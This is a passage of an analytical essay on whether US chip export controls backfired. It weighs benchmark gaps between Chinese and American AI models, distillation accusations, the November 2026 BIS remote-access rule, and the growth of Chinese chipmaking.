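Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its report, CAISI found V4-Pro about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI's method estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each question, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. V4-Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so on a typical question V4-Pro's odds were about a third of Opus 4.6's.

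V4-Pro did best on well-known public tests. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics competitions and came within a point of it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It was far behind on two tests that labs could not easily have trained for. It solved 46 percent of a semi-private set of abstract puzzles, against 63 percent for Opus 4.6, and scored 44 percent against 60 on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public benchmarks, or V4-Pro may be weaker at abstract reasoning and long programming tasks, since the private tests measure different skills. Either way, estimating the lag from public mathematics tests makes Chinese labs look more efficient than they are.

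The spread was even wider for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on a public ranking of front-end coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well behind them at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. The two agencies had run only a few tests by then, and hacking is a narrow skill. Even so, how far a lab lags depends on which skill is tested.

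CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is probably the best one for a general comparison in 2026, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included private ones. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the outcome, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average. The range of 1.6 to 2.8 is also based on an eight-month lag.

Prices are a worse guide to efficiency than any of these tests. Azhar and Petrovic note that Opus 4.6 cost 11 times as much as V4-Pro per input token and 28 times as much per output token. But Opus 4.6 is the stronger model, and two weeks earlier CAISI had used a V4-Pro price four times as high. DeepSeek's price can fall by three-quarters without any change in the compute used per token. At that higher price, CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks,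 with results ranging from 53 percent less expensive to 41 percent more expensive.

### One training run against another

National totals are also a poor measure of how much compute goes into a particular model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 percent of computing capacity and China 12 percent, but notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their capacity to train their leading models. A Chinese lab could therefore keep up in training for a while by putting a larger share of its chips into one run, though it would have fewer left for experiments and for users.

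Comparing individual runs avoids this problem. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and index scores, which have margins of error of several points.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI, US) | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, US) | February 2025 | 33 | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (China) | May 2025 | 4.0 | 141.8 |
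| Qwen3-235B, updated (Alibaba, China) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

The updated R1 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and matched it with an eighth of the compute. General progress over three months accounts for only a 1.4-fold reduction, which leaves a nearly sixfold difference. This comparison is better evidence of Chinese efficiency than the national totals, but it depends on an outside estimate of how much compute Anthropic used.

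But OpenAI's gpt-oss used about as much compute as the Chinese models, and it came within a few points of the updated R1. So at least one American lab with plenty of chips could also train a good model with little compute. The updated Qwen3 did better than gpt-oss with about the same compute, which suggests a Chinese advantage at this size, though their margins of error overlap slightly.

American labs also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. xAI used almost 90 times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, and Grok 3 scored lower than the updated R1. Epoch AI thinks xAI's models were probably inefficient for their size. The Chinese advantage therefore looks huge if Grok 3 is the American example and small if gpt-oss is. CAISI's private tests suggest that the large American models may also have abilities that an index of benchmark scores doesn't fully capture.

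### Distillation

None of these figures includes compute used by other labs. If a Chinese lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger American one, it gets some of the benefit of the American lab's training run, but the estimate counts only the Chinese lab's own compute, so the saving would look like efficiency to outsiders.

American companies and officials say this happened on a large scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it. Just Security reported that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and concluded that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone."

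On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), naming six Chinese companies and describing distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data taken from American models. Osmonbekov reported that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's own scientific work.

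The agencies' evidence is weaker for V3 than for later models. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them came out after both the original V3, released in December 2024, and the first R1. Three, including GPT-5, came out in August or September 2025. DeepSeek could have used those models for its later updates, but they cannot explain why the original V3 was cheap. Outputs from GPT-4 or GPT-4o could have helped, since both were available in time.

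The accusation matters more for later models. The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weak hacking results fit this explanation. A model trained on another model's answers could do well on the kinds of tasks those answers covered and badly on others. But tuning to public benchmarks would produce much the same pattern, so the uneven results don't show which happened.

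It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves, but narrow skills evidently take much less compute to copy than broad knowledge. Epoch AI looked at smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Distillation appeared to save several orders of magnitude of training compute on MATH, a set of competition problems. On the science questions in GPQA, the saving was several-fold. The smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept most of R1's ability on MATH (83.9 percent against 97.3) but less than half of its score on GPQA (33.8 against 71.5).

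Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a wide range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and it calls the evidence patchy. The method also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Even with distillation, labs still have to do their own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks.

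A several-fold saving would be enough to explain the whole remaining factor of 1.6 to 2.8, and possibly the factor of nearly 6 between R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that doesn't prove it does. DeepSeek's engineering savings are real and outsiders can inspect them, and American labs also distill their own large models into small ones. The available figures can't show whether a Chinese lab uses its chips unusually well, or uses them about as well as anyone else and learns from American models.

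A shortage of chips may also have encouraged distillation, since a lab that can't do a huge training run itself has more reason to train on the outputs of another lab's model. Scarcity could therefore have driven part of the apparent efficiency. Unlike the efficiency in the popular story, this kind would depend on American labs continuing to train large models and on Chinese labs keeping access to them.

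## What the answer implies for export controls

In January 2025, Brookings argued that DeepSeek's models showed the export controls might be speeding up Chinese AI instead of holding it back. On this view, a chip shortage led Chinese engineers to methods that use compute very efficiently, which made up for the chips they could not buy. The benefit would last, because China would eventually make its own leading chips and then have plenty of compute as well as efficient methods. Brookings concluded that the controls had failed and that the United States would do better to outcompete China by investing at home.

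Brookings also objected to the controls because smugglers were supplying a black market, Chinese companies could use chips in other countries, and American companies were losing sales. Those objections could be right even if scarcity never led to new training methods.

Many people in this debate have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and its co-founder Jensen Huang argued that China should keep access to Nvidia's chips, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Amodei runs a company that gains if its Chinese rivals have fewer chips. Brookings lists Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as donors, though it says donations do not influence its findings. All four compete with Chinese AI companies, but some also sell cloud computing abroad, so it is hard to say which policy would suit them.

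### Did the controls cause the methods?

Amodei thinks export controls mostly did not drive Chinese labs toward more efficient training methods. He thought DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as the major American labs, which is not a severe shortage, and credited its methods to talented engineers. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of RAND add that American companies also work within fixed compute budgets and constantly look for savings, which led them to release small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

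The history of the methods largely supports this, since American companies used both mixture-of-experts and 8-bit training before DeepSeek did. But the controls did affect some of the engineering, such as DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism and its work on Huawei's chips.

Lin and Heim also argue that if less compute led to better innovation, startups with little compute would lead the field, and they don't. This shows that efficient methods have not been enough to put a small lab in front, but small labs may still be finding such methods. A lab can be the most efficient in the world and still have a weaker model than a rival with 20 times the chips.

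The methods that the controls most plausibly caused saved less compute than others did, which is a deeper problem for the argument that the controls backfired. Working around the H800's slow links between chips recovered speed that the restriction had taken away, and American labs with H100s have less need to do this. Mixture-of-experts saved far more, but it works on any chip, so American labs can use it too.

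### Ten units of compute against one

Even if export controls led Chinese labs to develop more efficient training methods, whether China gains on the United States depends on what happens after those methods become public. Suppose a lab with 1 unit of compute competes with a lab that has 10. The smaller lab finds a way to get the same result with a third of the compute, so its one unit can do what used to take three. It publishes the method, and the larger lab later adopts it.

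On a made-up scale in Amodei's essay, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. The table applies this scale with one unit worth $1 million.

| Stage | Larger lab's effective compute | Smaller lab's effective compute | Ratio | Tasks solved by larger lab | Tasks solved by smaller lab |
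|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Only the smaller lab uses the method | 10 | 3 | 3.3 to 1 | 40% | 30% |
| Both labs use it | 30 | 3 | 10 to 1 | 50% | 30% |

The smaller lab closes about half the gap, then loses that gain when the larger lab adopts the method. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so it has only a short time to benefit from them alone. In early 2025, CSIS reported that American companies were already adapting its techniques.

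The ratio does not always return to where it started. The smaller lab keeps its gain if it keeps its method secret, and keeps part of the gain if the method suits its hardware better than the larger lab's. For example, if the larger lab gains a factor of only 1.2 because its links are faster, the final ratio is 12 to 3, or 4 to 1. A method of this kind would be the best evidence for the backfire argument, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek's work on the H800's links made training anything close to three times as efficient.

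The larger lab may already have known the method. In that case its effective compute was already 30, and the smaller lab's discovery narrows the ratio from 30:1 to 10:1. CSIS says that American companies had privately discovered some of DeepSeek's methods, so part of the apparent Chinese lead in efficiency was probably catching up. Catching up still narrows the gap, which would matter to anyone who had counted on American labs keeping their methods secret.

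In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can afford to build a model of a given ability (the "access effect"), and every developer can build a better model with the compute it has (the "performance effect"). For example, a smaller lab might become able to solve 30 percent of a set of tasks, which used to take three times as much compute, while a larger lab becomes able to solve 50 percent, which neither lab could do before. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the developers with the most compute will tend to reach new capabilities first, and that those capabilities will then spread.

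Efficiency can therefore help Chinese labs a great deal without narrowing the gap with American ones. The exception is a task that a model can learn to do as well as anyone needs. More compute adds nothing beyond that level, so a smaller lab that reaches it has caught up on that task permanently.

### How much lost compute a method can replace

The example keeps each lab's compute fixed, but American labs keep adding chips. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI that computing resources for AI were growing 4.6-fold a year in early 2025, while methods improved threefold a year. A lab that finds a threefold saving and keeps it secret can make up for

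log(3) ÷ log(4.6) ≈ 0.72 years

of a rival's growth, or a little under nine months. If the rival's compute only doubles each year, the saving lasts 19 months. After that the smaller lab needs another saving of the same size, in addition to the improvements that everyone finds.

Efficiency gains would fully offset the controls only if they kept pace with the chips that rivals add. Supporters of the backfire argument can reply that lasting scarcity would keep producing new gains. But after more than three years of controls, the Chinese efficiency advantage beyond general progress is only about 1.6- to 2.8-fold, and distillation may account for some or all of it.

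CSIS agrees with critics that the first controls did little to hold China back, and blames their design, which let Nvidia sell the H800 in large numbers. But it rejects the conclusion that advanced AI no longer needs many chips, because American labs keep building larger data centers to train better models.

### Delay, lead and deployment

Governments may use export controls to delay China from gaining a particular dangerous capability, to keep American models ahead of Chinese ones, or to limit how widely China can use AI. Efficient training methods affect each of these aims differently.

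They do the most damage to delay. Lin and Heim write that better methods have halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model after

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

without buying a single additional chip, as long as it can learn the new methods. If it also finds a threefold saving of its own, it needs only 14 months. The leader can't restore the original delay by adopting the same method, because the capability in question hasn't moved. (The real lag is closer to eight months, partly because Chinese labs have kept adding chips and may have learned from American models.)

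A training method's country of origin also makes no difference to how long export controls delay Chinese labs. A technique that Google publishes helps a Chinese lab reach a given capability just as much as one that DeepSeek invents. American research also steadily shortens that delay, so any methods the controls may have prompted Chinese labs to develop would only add to the effect.

A lead survives much better, as the example shows, because it depends on the ratio between the two sides. Amodei cares most about preserving a lead. He thinks that AI better than almost all people at almost everything will take millions of chips and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Such systems could help build their successors, so a country that builds them first might keep its advantage. He writes that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that smugglers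 could hide $1 billion worth of chips far more easily than $100 billion worth. On this view, DeepSeek's success with a moderate number of chips is weak evidence about whether the controls work.

Amodei's argument depends heavily on his forecast. If a lead of several months never becomes permanent, the controls bring a smaller benefit, and the United States has to keep working to maintain that benefit. He is also less interested in stopping China from using AI in general, and says everyone should benefit from it in science and medicine.

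Savings in inference, such as attention compression, can weaken limits on deployment by letting the same chips serve more people. But cheaper inference also attracts more use, so a lab can become much more efficient and still run short of chips. Lin and Heim worried about deployment because models that reason at length need a lot of compute after training. They wanted the United States to restrict the H20, whose fast memory suits that work.

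### The rule of November 2026

In early 2025, Lin and Heim also answered the backfire argument by saying that the controls had not had time to work, since DeepSeek had bought its A100s and H800s before the United States restricted them. This was a fair point, but people could keep making it indefinitely. Late 2026 offers a better test because several sources of chips shrank at once.

Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule against this on November 16, 2026. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Megaspeed rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia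 chips to China. The episode probably did more to prompt the rule than any new evidence about efficiency.

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the center will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. A data center that already has such customers must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing access to American chips. Recommender systems, such as those online stores use to suggest products, are exempt.

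The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies don't need one for their own data centers there if the chip suppliers file reports. That gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

BIS names both training and running advanced models as concerns, and gives examples such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Because these are particular capabilities, the controls aim partly to delay Chinese labs from reaching them, and efficient methods undermine that aim most.

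According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule defines "significant" as a total performance score above 12,000,000, on the same scale as the limits for single chips. An H100 or H800 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times as many.

With 760 H800s, V3's main training run would have taken almost five months instead of 54 days. But if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months after V3's release in December 2024, 760 such chips could train an equally good model in about three weeks by November 2026. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit to keep blocking the same capability. The limit would remain effective much longer at keeping China from training the newest models, because those models keep needing more compute.

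The limit also constrains training more than inference. It applies to the combined score of "linked" data centers, which share work over a network as if they were one. Several small sites joined for one large training run would probably count as linked. A company running a model for users can divide its users among separate sites, each below the limit, because one user's conversation doesn't depend on another's.

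### What Chinese companies reported

On an earnings call two days after BIS filed the rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions would lengthen the training of the next version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Lau also said that Chinese companies had less advanced compute whether they leased capacity abroad or built it (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Tencent gave up some computing contracts it had already paid for, according to 卫夕指北 (2026, *小微日活3000万*).

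On the same call, Lau said that Tencent's compute efficiency was rising quickly every year and that it had trained its latest model, Hy4, very efficiently, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026). He still expected the next model to take longer. By its president's account, then, Tencent's efficient methods had not made up for the lost compute, which bears directly on the backfire argument. However, Lau did not say how long the delay would be, and a company whose model is late has reason to blame U.S. export controls.

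James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, however, expected no effect on its cloud business, because it mostly serves users with finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent's cloud revenue growth had just risen from 21 to 35 percent, partly because it was renting chips to other companies.

Alibaba was less confident about its cloud. Its AI and cloud revenue had grown 53 percent in the past year, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested that growth could slow to between 30 and 45 percent before returning to 50 percent or more by 2028. After a year at the slower rates, revenue would be 5 to 15 percent lower than if growth had continued at 53 percent, a modest shortfall. Wu said it was too early to know how the rule would affect the Qwen models.

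These are forecasts that executives made within days of the rule, and existing data centers still had three months to get licenses. Chan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that overseas data centers could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If China lost that third, labs would need methods 1.5 times as efficient to do the same work, which would take a little under five months to develop at the historical rate of improvement. The delay would be much longer for a lab that trained mostly on rented chips, and there might be almost none for a lab with its own.

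DeepSeek's problems began too early for the rule to have caused them. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) dates the new restrictions on its free app and website to Sunday, November 15, the day before BIS filed the rule. Some users reached a daily limit in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026), and DeepSeek cut the maximum length of a single input to about 40,000 characters.

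Rapid growth in demand explains at least part of this. According to Yicai's Chinese report, V4.1-Flash processed 15.8 trillion tokens in one week in mid-September on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In the second week of November it processed 59.2 trillion there, more than any other model. The free app's limits do not apply to developers who pay for each request. DeepSeek's model had an exceptionally small cache, but people used it so much that the company still ran out of capacity.

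Money was probably not the main obstacle, since DeepSeek had reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) in October. The limits therefore suggest that DeepSeek still needed more chips despite its efficiency. They do not show how much of the shortage American policy caused, because any company can run short when demand nearly quadruples in two months.

Reports about smaller labs are harder to assess. EconoTimes, summarizing a Bloomberg broadcast, said Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had delayed its next model because of the new restrictions. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expected companies that only build AI models to suffer most. Sun thought DeepSeek might do better than the others because it had designed its software and hardware for efficiency and already used Huawei's chips. If Sun is right, past scarcity will have left DeepSeek better prepared for the next round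 of restrictions, which is a smaller benefit than proponents of the backfire argument claim.

### Chip rules and the crackdown on distillation

In September, two months before the rule, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either policy could be the cause. Ahmed lists both, along with the state of China's own chips, as threats to Chinese labs.

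Losing chips slows training and limits how many people a company can serve. Losing access to American models' outputs removes a cheap source of training data but doesn't reduce the number of chips a lab has. Tencent's delay and Alibaba's slower cloud growth therefore point to the chip rules, since both companies blamed a shortage of compute. Zhipu's delay is harder to interpret because the secondhand report doesn't say what the company was short of.

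Comparing labs over a longer period could help separate the effects. The rule on overseas data centers should most hurt labs that rented a lot of compute abroad, whether or not they copied American models. A successful crackdown on distillation should most hurt labs that relied on copying, and it should affect the quality of their models more than the time between releases. There is no public data yet on how much each lab rented or copied.

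Restrictions on chips and on distillation also affect each other, because a shortage of chips gives labs more reason to copy American models. If the United States restricted chips but not distillation, labs would make up for some of the lost compute by training on those models' answers.

Part of the chip shortage in late 2026 came from neither policy, because Beijing had blocked most purchases of the H200.

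### Faster Chinese chipmaking

The backfire argument is stronger for chips than for training methods. When Chinese companies can't count on Nvidia, they buy from Chinese chipmakers, which gives those chipmakers money, experience and engineers willing to fix their software. British inventors responded similarly when American cotton was scarce during the Civil War, improving the machines for Indian cotton. Because a chip industry stays where it is, this gain would last longer than one from a training method, which soon spreads to every lab.

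Chinese executives are optimistic about domestic chips. Lau predicted that the controls would speed up the domestic chip industry and that all Chinese AI companies would come to rely on it. Wu said that Alibaba was developing domestic compute faster than it had originally expected and that its chips could already train very large models. Both had reason to reassure investors, but AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) also reports experts' view that the new restrictions give Beijing more reason to develop domestic chips quickly.

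Chinese chipmakers still have far to go. A researcher cited by EconoTimes estimated that Chinese-made chips provide about a third of the AI computing capacity inside China. Another third comes from chips bought under license or before the controls, and the rest from chips that evaded the rules. The researcher's group put China's share of the world's AI computing at about 10 percent. Chinese-made chips would then account for only about 3 percent of the world total, although the estimate is uncertain, especially for smuggling.

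Huawei makes the leading Chinese chips. In early 2025, Lin and Heim called Huawei uncompetitive because its Ascend 910B performed only 1.2 times as well as the 910, while leading companies tripled performance from one generation to the next. Huawei had also depended on foreign factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, had made at least hundreds of thousands of the main components of AI chips for Huawei, in violation of the controls.

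Huawei's chips have improved since then, but Liang Wenfeng estimated that one Nvidia GB300 still does the work of four Ascend 950s. He thought it would take 200,000 Ascend 950s to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. That is about as many AI chips as analysts expected Huawei to make in all of 2025, and more than ten times as many as Huawei reportedly allocated to DeepSeek.

Demand alone can't increase production if factories lack equipment and memory, and the United States restricts both. The December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory came about five months after news of them leaked, and Lin and Heim say this delay gave China time to stockpile. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to get foreign factories to make their advanced chips. CSIS thinks such measures can at best slow China's chipmakers. It reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei,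 told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working toward more than 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

Stopping Nvidia's sales to China creates customers for Huawei, but restricting chipmaking equipment and memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Someone who worries mainly about Chinese chipmaking could therefore favor selling Nvidia chips to China while keeping the equipment controls.

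That policy might have worked better in 2022 than it would now. Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years before the controls, so some of the growth in Chinese chipmaking would have happened anyway. American sales also can't take customers from Huawei if Beijing blocks the purchases. It refused most H200 purchases, which suggests that, at least for a time, it valued a protected market for domestic chips more than the extra compute.

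How much this form of backfire matters depends on timing. Alibaba expects its chip production to rise sharply in 2027 or 2028, and Ren's target is for 2028. If Amodei is right that the decisive period for AI is 2026 and 2027, most of those chips will come too late to affect it. If AI develops over a longer period, the controls may give the United States a few years of advantage and then leave it facing a stronger Chinese chip industry.
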